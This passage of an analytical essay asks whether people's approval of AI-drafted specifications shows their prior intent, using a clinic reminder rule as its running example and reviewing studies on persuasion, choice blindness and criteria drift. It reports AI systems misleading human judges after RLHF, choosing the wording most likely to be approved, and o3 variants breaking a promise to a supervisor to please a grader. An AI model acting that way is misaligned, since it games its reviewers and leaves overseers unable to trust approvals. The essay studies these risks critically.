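There is also reason to think the AI did not cause all 38. Estimating tumour cells by eye is notoriously inconsistent, and an expert who looks at the same image twice may give estimates on different sides of 25% even without advice. The researchers had no group that repeated the task unaided, so they could not subtract these cases.

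Their other analysis supports the same conclusion as the count, however. When they modelled each final estimate as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the expert's had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Even when the AI's estimate was less accurate than the expert's first one, it had a weight of 0.30. The experts were also more confident with the AI than without it, and those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more.

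Half the assessments had a ten-second countdown. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

The clinic manager approved a bad rule because nothing in it brought the confidential patients to mind. But the pathologists had the evidence in front of them, and some still switched to a wrong judgment of an image they had judged correctly a few weeks before. So a principal may think of the right case, have the right view of it, and still approve the wrong completion.

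We don't know how often this happens with specifications. The pathologists had each committed to an answer beforehand, which probably made them harder to sway than a manager who has never tried to write a rule. But a manager may feel surer about how the clinic treats its patients than a pathologist does about whether a crowded slide is 20% or 30% tumour. Rosbach and colleagues found that people relied less on the AI if they had more experience or had been more confident when working alone.

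Other research suggests that the bias is common but varies in strength. Rosbach and colleagues cite a review of several medical specialties in which wrong advice overturned correct decisions in 6% to 11% of cases, and a meta-analysis in which such advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

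They also describe a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system, which is closer to what someone does at an approval screen. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a favourable view of AI.

Approval screens usually make it much easier to approve than to object. The clinic manager could accept the texting rule with one click, but correcting it would have meant remembering the confidential patients, working out the exception, and typing it in. Waypoint's users still have to remember such exceptions themselves, but they can comment on the exact sentence they object to. This saves some effort and may be one reason they made more corrections.

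## Whether showing a formulation reveals an intention or creates one

The manager could have drawn on their habit of telephoning to correct the texting rule, though this would have taken some effort. But they may have had no view on the 24 hours' notice in the same rule, or on many other details in a completion. Where they had no view, the first premise of the argument for trusting approvals fails, because there was no earlier intent to recognise.

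Suppose the model asks about the notice period separately and the manager replies, "Yes, that's what I meant." This could happen in at least three ways. In *retrieval*, the manager already wanted 24 hours' notice, and the draft brought it to mind. In *construction*, the manager had no view, considered the 24-hour period while reading the draft, and came to want it. In *deference*, the manager accepted 24 hours because the model proposed it, and still has no view.

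The manager's words are the same each time, so a researcher would have to look at what the manager says and does on other occasions:

| Occasion | Retrieval | Construction | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month before the draft, someone asks how much notice to give | "A day" | No firm answer, or one that depends on the question | No firm answer |
| A month after the draft, someone asks the same | "A day" | "A day", if the new view has lasted | No firm answer, or a memory of the draft |
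| The first draft says 48 hours instead | Objects | Approves, and comes to want 48 | Approves |
| A later draft changes 24 hours to 48 | Objects | Objects, if the new view has lasted | Approves |
| Staff ring patients with reminders | Already a day ahead | A day ahead from now on | Whenever they did before |

Asking the manager again a month later can expose some mistaken approvals, but it cannot show whether the draft revealed an intention the manager already had or created a preference that lasted. To distinguish the two, the researcher needs an answer the manager gave before seeing the draft.

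When there is no earlier answer to compare with, showing people rival proposals can help test whether their approval reveals an intention. Suppose a researcher randomly splits a large group of managers in half and shows one half a rule with 24 hours' notice and the other half the same rule with 48. If 90% of each half approve, then about 10% of all the managers would reject the first version and about 10% would reject the second. At least about 80% would therefore approve whichever version they saw, so their approval cannot show that they wanted one figure rather than the other.

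These managers may still have had an intent. A manager who wants "reasonable notice" is right to approve both versions, because both are in *I*, the set of systems they would accept, but the approval doesn't show which figure would suit the clinic better.

The value of an approval as evidence also depends on whether an observer wants to learn what the manager wanted beforehand or what the manager will want later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that of 100 managers who approve the 24 hours, 40 retrieved the wish, 40 constructed it and 20 deferred. The approval then matches what the manager specifically wanted beforehand in only 40 cases, but it may match what the manager will want next month in 80.

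### Preferences formed by the question

Psychologists call a preference *constructed* if a person forms it while answering a question instead of retrieving it from memory. The idea owes much to experiments with pairs of bets that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971. In each pair, one bet offered a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large one, and the average winnings were about the same. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play. But when asked to price each bet, the same people often priced the riskier one higher.

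A person with a fixed ranking of the two bets would give the same order both times. One common explanation is that asking for a price draws attention to the size of the prize, since both are sums of money, while choosing between bets gives more weight to the chance of winning. Something similar could happen at the clinic. The manager might think about patients' working hours when asked "How much notice do patients need?" but mainly look for something wrong with 24 when asked "Is 24 hours all right?"

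*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an even simpler case, in which the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people instead cited differences they thought they saw in the stockings.

This makes a principal's reasons weaker evidence of what they intended beforehand. The manager could defend 24 hours well, perhaps by pointing out that patients forget earlier reminders, even after approving it mainly because that number was in the draft.

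None of this shows that people construct every preference. They usually have more to recall about things they deal with often, such as the clinic staff's weekly calls to the confidential patients. But completions add many details that principals have rarely had to decide, such as notice periods and how many times to retry a failed message, and these are more like the unfamiliar bets.

### Criteria that change as people use them

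In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners, all experienced in building software on language models, set up automatic checks on a model's answers. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria for a good answer, and participants could edit them. Participants then marked answers as good or bad, and EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their marks.

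Participants ran into a "catch-22". They needed criteria to mark the answers, but they had to mark answers to find out what their criteria were. Two of them first required every entity to be a proper noun, and marked an answer as bad if any entity was not. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that *most* were. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," began to wonder whether the model could name Nike if the tweet mentioned it only in a hashtag.

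Shankar and colleagues named this effect *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant twice marked an answer as bad without believing it was bad, to be consistent with earlier marks.

The drift is awkward for anyone who relies on approvals, because the people whose criteria drifted had already recognised their criteria in a model's suggestions. Eight of the nine participants, including all five whose criteria drifted, were pleasantly surprised by how well EvalGen's suggestions reflected what they wanted. Four of those five had seen the suggestions before they marked any answers. One of them said afterwards that the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first.

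The participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to the answers in front of them, and new answers would keep arriving. They compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they see more students' work.

It is less clear whether the participants were discovering their standards or changing them. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that "every" was stricter than they had wanted, or they may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing to meet it. In the clinic, a manager who wants every patient reminded might see several drafts that leave out people without mobile phones, and decide that reaching most patients is good enough.

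*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) takes up this question. The researchers asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had received help from such professionals to write criteria for AI answers to three requests in their field. For each request, participants wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three model-written answers. Five language models did the same task.

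Some of the later criteria seem to reflect views that people already held. After one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered unsuitable, the dietitian added that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. The dietitian very likely held this professional opinion before reading the answer.

Other criteria seem to have come from the answers themselves. After reading an answer that began by saying a product was a poor choice for the user, one dietitian wrote that answers should make clear "right away" whether a product is ideal. Dietitians, teachers, lay people and language models all converged on features of the answers they had read. The dietitians had written no criteria about how easy an answer should be to understand before they read any answers, but afterwards they added an average of about four each.

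Szymanski and colleagues wonder how much of this is genuine drift and how much resembles *overfitting*, in which a machine-learning model learns the quirks of its examples instead of the general pattern. Their study cannot separate the two because everyone in a field read the same answers. The dietitians surely wanted answers that patients could understand all along, and may have thought this too obvious to write down.

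A researcher could investigate whether answers shape dietitians' standards or help them find standards they already hold by showing some dietitians blunt answers and others gentle ones. If each group came to favour the style it had seen, the answers would be shaping the standards. If both groups ended up with the same standard, the answers would probably have helped them find it.

### Defending a choice one did not make

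Preferences can also seem to change without the person noticing. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, an experimenter showed each participant two photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on some trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead. According to Wu, participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. They often gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had never made. This failure to notice the swap is called *choice blindness*.

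Wu repeated the trick with text. Fifty online annotators compared two AI responses, selected the better one and explained why, a kind of work that AI companies use to train language models. On four of each person's trials, or 200 in all, the page that asked for the explanation showed the rejected response under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected. The annotators failed to detect 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

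In one trial, an annotator compared two responses about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the name by the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it for "specific and accurate information" and quoted the part about brightness, which was not in the response the annotator had chosen.

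The 91% probably overstates how easily someone could swap a principal's wishes. The annotators were judging unfamiliar text on subjects in which they had no stake, and many of their preferences were probably weak. They agreed with the existing labels for the same responses only 56% of the time, and guessing would have given about 50%. They also had to spot the swap from memory, because the page no longer showed the other response.

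Some annotators may have noticed more than they reported. In some trials, the annotator's reasons fitted the original choice better than they fitted the text on the page. Nine people who had reported no swap described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

People are better at noticing changes when their own convictions are at stake. Wu cites research in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. People detected only a third to a half of the reversals, though that is far more than 9%.

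The closest equivalent at an approval screen is a draft that attributes its content to the principal. Suppose the manager had asked for two days' notice and the model's summary began, "As you requested, patients will get a text 24 hours ahead." The manager might miss the change and, if a colleague asked about the timing, explain why 24 hours is best. The participants in Mircea and colleagues' study were better protected because they could compare the model's version with their own.

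Giving such an explanation may make the new preference last. Wu cites experiments in which people who were led to believe they had chosen a face they had rejected went on to prefer it in later choices. In others, people whose political answers were secretly reversed shifted how they intended to vote. A manager could therefore come to want what a model wrote by mistake, and would then give a researcher the same answer a month later.

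### Suggestions while writing and suggestions in passing

Choice blindness depends on deception, but a model can also influence people by openly helping them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions. Some of them used an assistant that offered to complete their sentences, always in favour of one side. *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (Science News) gives the example of a participant who typed "In my view" while writing about the death penalty. The assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

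The first experiment, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, had 1,485 participants and concerned standardised testing in schools. People who wrote with the assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The effect was weaker in another group, who read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without it.

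In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task, so they could see that people who used the assistant had moved away from positions they already held, while people without it had not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

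Construction explains these results better than simple deference does, because people gave the new opinions in a survey after they had finished using the assistant. But the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or simply had the assistant's arguments freshest in mind. The experiments also measured only short-term effects, so the old opinions may have returned within a week.

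Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their sessions with a similar assistant, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers often began reading suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas. Judging suggestions became central to the work, and writers then developed ideas the suggestions had introduced. The topics of the suggestions strongly predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers allowed for text writers had accepted directly. Yet the writers felt fully in control, because they could always edit the result.

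A principal can also edit a specification, and may feel in control for the same reason. But an edit brings the text closer to the principal's view only if they have a view that did not come from the text.

A large field experiment seems to point the other way. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some unknowingly received a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for the full eight weeks, and some of these then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

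The eight weeks of covert argument hardly moved anybody, while the single open conversation had about the same effect as the biased writing assistant:

| | Biased writing assistant | Covert chatbot | Open argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people were doing | Writing an essay on the issue | Tasks of their own choosing | Discussing the issue |
| How many met the model's view | Everyone who wrote with the assistant | 60% had at least one conversation that mentioned the issue | Everyone in the group |
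| When researchers measured opinions | After writing | At the end of eight weeks | Straight after the conversation |
| Shift on a five-point scale | Almost 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

The experiments used different issues, models and questions, so the close match between the first and last columns may be partly luck. The gap between the last two columns is more reliable, because Velez and colleagues measured both in the same experiment.

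Persuasive conversations were rare, which explains part of that gap. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and other features to encourage the topic. But even for people who had a persuasive conversation because of the instruction, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open argument.

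Brevity and distraction may explain some of the rest. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one, and people came across the covert ones while doing something else. The effect may also fade. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people for whom the subject had a chance to come up within a day of the final survey, although Velez and colleagues caution against reading this comparison as causal.

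They also gave participants a similarly subtle chatbot and told them to discuss social media with it. This shifted participants' opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. So a fairly gentle instruction can have a lasting effect once people are paying attention to the topic.

Someone who reviews a completion is in much the same position as the essay writers. The completion is about the decision they are making, they have to read it to review it, and they usually answer at once. The covert chatbot's weak effect is therefore little reassurance about approvals, though it is more reassuring about the possibility that a model could gradually lead a manager to want text messages through weeks of unrelated conversation.

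Still, the essay experiments may show a larger effect on people's views than an ordinary completion would have. The researchers told the assistant to favour one side, whereas a model drafting a reminder rule usually has no instruction to promote text messages (models trained to win approval are a separate problem). A manager may also have firmer views about their own patients than most people have about standardised testing, though probably not about the notice period.

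In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real personal conflicts with an AI system. A label warning that the system might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust the system less, but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

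DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. Before a conversation about economics, they told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A warning like this may work because it identifies an opponent and so gives people a reason to argue back.

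People seem to argue back less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed, so there seemed little point in trying to change it.

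That reason should be weaker at an approval screen, because the model will rewrite the rule as soon as the manager asks. But a manager who has no view on the notice period has no alternative to argue for.

### Whether an endorsed suggestion is the person's own

Suppose a manager wants something only because a model suggested it. On one view, the intent is still the manager's own if the manager endorses it on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended a version of this view in the 1970s, holding roughly that a desire is a person's own if they want to be moved by it, whatever caused it.

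The best argument for this view is that people get most of their intentions from outside sources. Managers learn from colleagues, conferences and their last workplace. If an outside suggestion disqualified an intention, very few of their intentions would count. If Bratman is right that people's plans are normally partial, then filling a gap when somebody points it out is an ordinary way to form an intention.

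Suppose the model's draft of the clinic's specification includes a link that lets patients cancel by text, so that someone else can have the appointment. The manager had never thought of this. After discussing it with the nurses and trying it for a month, the manager sees the waiting list shrink and decides to keep the link. It would be strange to tell the manager that they don't really want the link because the idea came from a model.

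The opposing view is that approval cannot validate a proposal if the proposal also produced the standard the person uses to judge it. A teacher who writes the marking scheme from one student's answer will give that student full marks, however bad the answer is. Szymanski and colleagues worry similarly about language models that derive criteria from the answers they are judging, because those criteria may make errors in the answers look legitimate.

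John Christman raised a related objection to Frankfurt. He argued that the history of a desire matters too, and that a desire is not fully a person's own if they would have resisted the way it developed, had they paid attention to it. Many of the essay writers denied that the assistant had influenced them, and some might well have resisted if they had noticed the influence.

The best example for this side is the purpose of the reminder system. Suppose the model's draft begins, "The aim is to reduce missed appointments using as little staff time as possible." The manager, who has never put the aim into words, finds this statement sensible and adopts it. A month later, the manager reviews the telephone calls to the confidential clinic's patients, decides that they take too much staff time, and replaces them with texts. The manager has considered that a relative might read a text, and sincerely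 endorses the change.

If the draft had instead begun, "The aim is to make sure that patients who need care receive it," the same manager, with the same facts, might have kept the calls and endorsed that decision just as sincerely.

A defender of endorsement can reply that the manager has not reflected enough and should examine the aim as well as the calls. The reply is fair if the manager has an earlier commitment to judge the aim by, such as a promise of discretion to the patients. Remembering that promise might lead the manager to restore the calls. But if no earlier commitment bears on the choice, the manager may keep either aim after further reflection.

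The cancellation link is less troubling because the manager judged it by the waiting list, which presumably mattered to the clinic before the model wrote anything. The trial could also have gone badly. For the staff-time aim, the draft supplied both the proposal and the measure of its success.

Rejecting every standard that comes from a proposal, however, would be too strict. A draft that mentions patients who cannot read English might lead the manager to see for the first time that reaching them is part of the job. The manager then has a better standard, and the fact that it came from the draft is no reason to discard it.

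The two sides can agree if they separate what the manager wants now from what the approval shows about earlier intent. A sincere endorsement is good evidence that the manager now wants to include these patients, and the clinic should act on it. It is much weaker evidence that the manager wanted this before seeing the draft. If the manager would have endorsed either statement of the aim with equal conviction, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the approval doesn't help determine which aim the manager had earlier.

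## When the model decides what is shown

The manager who would have endorsed either statement of the aim saw only the one the model wrote. By the time a draft reaches the manager, the model has interpreted the request, picked the details to add and chosen the words. The manager can judge only the result, so these choices affect how much can be learned from an approval.

### One draft and no rivals

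People can recognise a rule they would like only if somebody shows it to them. The request to "remind patients who tend to miss appointments" also fits a rule that the receptionist telephones everyone on a list, and the manager might have preferred that rule on seeing it. But the model proposed only texting, so the obvious alternative was to send no reminders, which is clearly worse.

Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the right design and the design right*, measured how the lack of rivals affects people's judgements. They drew three paper versions of a touch screen for controlling a house's heating and cooling, and 48 students and recent graduates tried them out on tasks such as programming the temperature for a vacation. Thirty-six people tried one design each, and the other 12 tried all three. These are the average scores out of ten:

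| Design | People who saw only this one | People who saw all three |
|---|---|---|
| Dials and clocks | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines and sliders | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The fall for the drop-down lists could be chance. People who saw all three also made fewer than half as many positive comments about each design. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it outright, whereas three of the 12 who saw all three rejected one. (Those 12 had three designs each to reject, so the scores are better evidence than the rejections.)

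The scores fell for the good designs as well as for the weakest one, and the gap between the best and worst scores grew only from 1.2 points to 1.5. Seeing competing designs therefore seems to have raised people's standards more than it improved their ability to tell good designs from bad. Higher standards are still useful when people approve too readily. Tohidi and colleagues suspect that people criticise more freely when they can see that nobody has committed to one option yet. When a model presents only one finished draft, it looks as if that commitment has already been made.

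Asking for changes may not reveal the missing alternatives. Dow (2010) warns that refining a design through feedback can keep designers from seeing alternatives and leave them with the best version of their first idea. A manager who asks for more notice will get a texting rule with 48 hours instead of 24, and five rounds of such requests may produce an excellent texting rule without showing the manager any other kind of rule.

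### What neither the model nor the manager mentions

When the model writes a draft, it tends to leave out whatever conflicts with its training. The manager then rejects whatever looks wrong on reading, before the system acts on the draft. Any mistake that remains therefore fits the model's training and looks right to the manager.

*The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* argues that tacit knowledge is scarce in training data. This is true of the clinic's telephone habit, but not of everything one person leaves unsaid, because other people may have written the same thing down many times. For example, the manager did not say that a reminder should give the time of the appointment, or that it should not arrive at three in the morning, but a model will very probably get both right.

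Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt does not state. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then wrote prompts that each stated some of the requirements and checked whether the models' outputs met the rest. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of a model's outputs satisfied it.

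The models supplied requirements that people had left out in 41.1% of cases. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as a warning about bad weather, which apply only in some situations. So models can supply a good deal of what people leave out, and the argument from scarce training data is too broad.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably guess more. On the other hand, a language model helped to collect the requirements, partly by brainstorming, and other models may well meet unprompted a need that one model can think of. None of the 60 was a private fact about one workplace, as the telephone habit is. That habit is also conditional, since it applies only to patients of one clinic.

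This difference affects which mistakes survive review. Suppose the reminder system has 100 unstated needs, of which 80 are common knowledge and 20 are specific to the clinic. The model meets 95% of the common needs but only 10% of the local ones, so it misses 4 common needs and 18 local ones. The manager notices 90% of the missing common needs, because readers expect them, but only 10% of the missing local ones. About 17 omissions survive, nearly all of them local. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a better general model might not help much. Even if it met every common need, about 16 omissions would remain.

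The manager knows about the telephone calls but overlooks them, partly because the model left them out and nothing in the text is a reminder of them.

Good prose can make the omission harder to notice. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* cites research in which people trusted a text more when it was easier to read, whether or not it was valid. It warns that fluent requirements may look plausible to reviewers even when they don't preserve what stakeholders intended.

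Giving the model the clinic's records might help. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) distinguishes *implicit* context, which someone could in principle infer from other information, from *tacit* context, which nobody has documented and people may not be conscious of. The telephone habit might count as implicit for a model that could read the call records, but tacit context leaves only a faint "digital shadow" in such records.

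Shaw once visited a chemical plant that had installed a central control room with data from all over the site. The company found that it had less control than it expected. Experienced operators used to anticipate problems when they noticed a new smell or a change of sound as they walked around, and they could not do this from the control room. A model's input would not have included these signals either, even if it had every reading from the plant.

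### Approving a translation

Sometimes the principal does not read the specification the system will follow. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) describes a tool that turns ordinary requests into *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating how quantities such as speed or position must behave over time. Most people cannot read it, so the tool translates each formula back into English. The user either accepts this *back-translation* or explains what is wrong, in which case the tool tries again, up to ten times.

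In one example, a user asks for a projector blackout blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The model writes:

**F**₍₀,₃₀₀₎ *blind closed*

**F** means "at some point", and the numbers give the interval in seconds. The back-translation therefore reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the model replaces **F** with **G**, which means "throughout".

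The correction depended on an accurate back-translation. If the tool had rendered the first formula as "the blind stays closed for the next 300 seconds", the user would have rightly accepted it, since that was exactly what they wanted. The formula would still have allowed the blind to close for one second. The user could not have caught this mistake by reading more carefully, because it was not in the text they read.

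Ye and Yin recognise this risk. Their back-translator receives only the formula, never the user's request, so it cannot describe what the user asked for instead of what the formula requires. This seems sensible, because a model given both texts might well produce a summary closer to the request than to the formula. The back-translator also works from the formula's logical structure, which makes thresholds and time limits easier to preserve.

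The tool performed very well when language models did the judging. Three models compared requests with back-translations and voted on whether to accept the formulas, and their verdicts agreed with experts' labels in 398 of 400 cases. They accepted 248 of the 249 correct formulas and one of the 151 faulty ones. Correct formulas were therefore about 150 times as likely to be accepted as faulty ones, but this likelihood ratio is very uncertain because it depends on a single false acceptance. Experts also checked 634 formulas that the automatic process had accepted and found 629 correct.

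But those models had the requirement in writing. When a request was incomplete, an expert corrected it, and the models judged the formula against the corrected request. The test therefore shows that a judge can reliably compare two texts, which is easier than comparing a text with an unwritten intent.

Ye and Yin also tried the tool with real users, in 280 sessions covering 40 requests and seven language models. Users accepted a formula in 202 sessions. With the weakest model, they accepted one in only 3 of 40 sessions within the ten rounds, so they were not simply accepting whatever they were shown. The study reports whether users accepted a formula, but not whether that formula was right, so it does not give a false-approval rate.

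Another of their experiments shows how much harm a modest false-approval rate can do. They made the automatic judge wrongly accept faulty formulas 10% of the time. For one mid-sized model, the share of requests that ended in acceptance rose to 92.0%, but the share that ended in a correct formula fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, so only about 68% of the accepted formulas were correct.

The harm is this large because the loop gives the judge several chances to accept a faulty formula. If the model produces a faulty formula in all ten rounds, and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The accuracy of the strongest model, which rarely needed a second round, fell by only two points.

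The clinic has a similar problem if the manager reads a sentence but the clinic runs a program. The manager might approve a rule for patients who have "missed two or more visits", while the program treats visits the clinic cancelled as missed. The sentence describes what the manager wants, but the manager's approval is no evidence that the program follows it.

### Choosing the wording that passes

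A model can also weaken an approval without misdescribing anything, by choosing among accurate descriptions. Here are two wordings of the clinic's rule:

- Text patients 24 hours ahead if they have missed two or more visits in the past year.
- Text patients 24 hours ahead if they have missed two or more visits in the past year, including patients of the confidential clinic.

Both describe the same system, but the manager approves the first and would reject the second. A model that chose by predicting the manager's approval would choose the first.

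In the earlier example, which uses invented rates, the model's inference is right with probability 0.70. The manager approves a single wording 95% of the time if the inference is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong, so an approved inference is right with probability 0.88.

Now suppose the model writes five wordings of the same inference and shows one that it correctly predicts the manager will approve. A wrong inference fails only if the manager would have rejected all five. If the manager's reactions to the five are independent, the chance that a wrong inference passes is

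1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A right inference passes almost every time, so the probability that an approved inference is right becomes

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.83) ≈ 0.74

This is barely better than the 0.70 the observer started with. The likelihood ratio has fallen from 3.2 to 1.2, although the manager's judgement of any particular wording has not changed. More wordings make it worse:

| Wordings the model writes | Share of wrong inferences that pass | Share of all inferences that pass | Probability of a match after a yes |
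|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 76% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 51% | 85% | 0.82 |
| 5 | 83% | 95% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 97% | 99% | 0.71 |

With five wordings, managers approve 95% of what they see. They would approve the same share if the model were always right and wrote one wording each time.

Managers sometimes reject a sound rule because the model has phrased it badly, and selection reduces these rejections. Out of 1,000 rules, choosing from five wordings gets about 35 more sound rules approved, but also about 160 more faulty ones.

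The calculation assumes that the model predicts the manager's reactions perfectly. If it could not predict them at all, choosing among the five would have no effect, and the answer would return to 0.88. The calculation also assumes that the reactions are independent, which is too pessimistic. A manager who had a complaint last week about a text to a confidential patient will probably object however the model phrases the rule.

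Suppose half of the wrong inferences have a fault that no wording can hide, and managers approve any given wording of the other half 60% of the time. The average approval rate for a single wording of a wrong inference is still 30%. With five wordings, about 49% of the wrong inferences pass, and an approved inference is right with probability 0.83. Selection still weakens the approval, but about a third as much.

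### Whether training favours approval

This selection can happen in advance, during training, if training rewards the kinds of wording that people approve. The model then does not have to write five drafts for each manager.

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. People had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten minutes to judge each short program. They saw work from before and after training, without knowing which was which, and earned more for judging correctly.

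Training raised approval in all three set-ups but hardly improved the work. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false-approval rate rose sharply:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

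The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

There is good reason to doubt that ordinary training would have produced this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, which scored the answers, never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument that sounded right but could not check whether the answer was correct.

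Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, so people may well have been easier to mislead with the original trained models. It is unclear how often normal training creates such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

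The flaw they found is easier to fix for passages than for specifications. A developer can give the reward model the whole passage, but no document contains everything the clinic manager wants. A reward model trained on managers' approvals could learn what they tend to approve, but it would have no independent record of their intent to check those approvals against.

However, the experiment was quite different from specification writing. Each task had a known right answer, the judges had no needs of their own at stake, and the models were small and are now old. The experiment shows that training can raise people's false-approval rate under bad conditions, but nobody has measured whether ordinary training raises it for specifications, or by how much.

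In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval in particular. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

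A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. The researchers found a similar trend when the documents disagreed about harmless points of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, but the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

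This study resembles an approval screen even less. The grader was a program rather than a person, the researchers had planted the beliefs, which were false, and nobody approved a specification. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Their results suggest that a model that came to treat the manager's approval as its grade might put that approval ahead of what the manager wanted. No one has tested whether models treat approvals this way when they write specifications.

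### Human analysts also choose what to show

A human analyst, like an AI model, guesses what a client means, drops most of the possibilities and writes up the rest persuasively. Tohidi and colleagues quote a head of design who says that a designer with only one idea "would probably be fired". This head of design expects about five ideas at an early formal review, distilled from hundreds, and the client never sees the rest.

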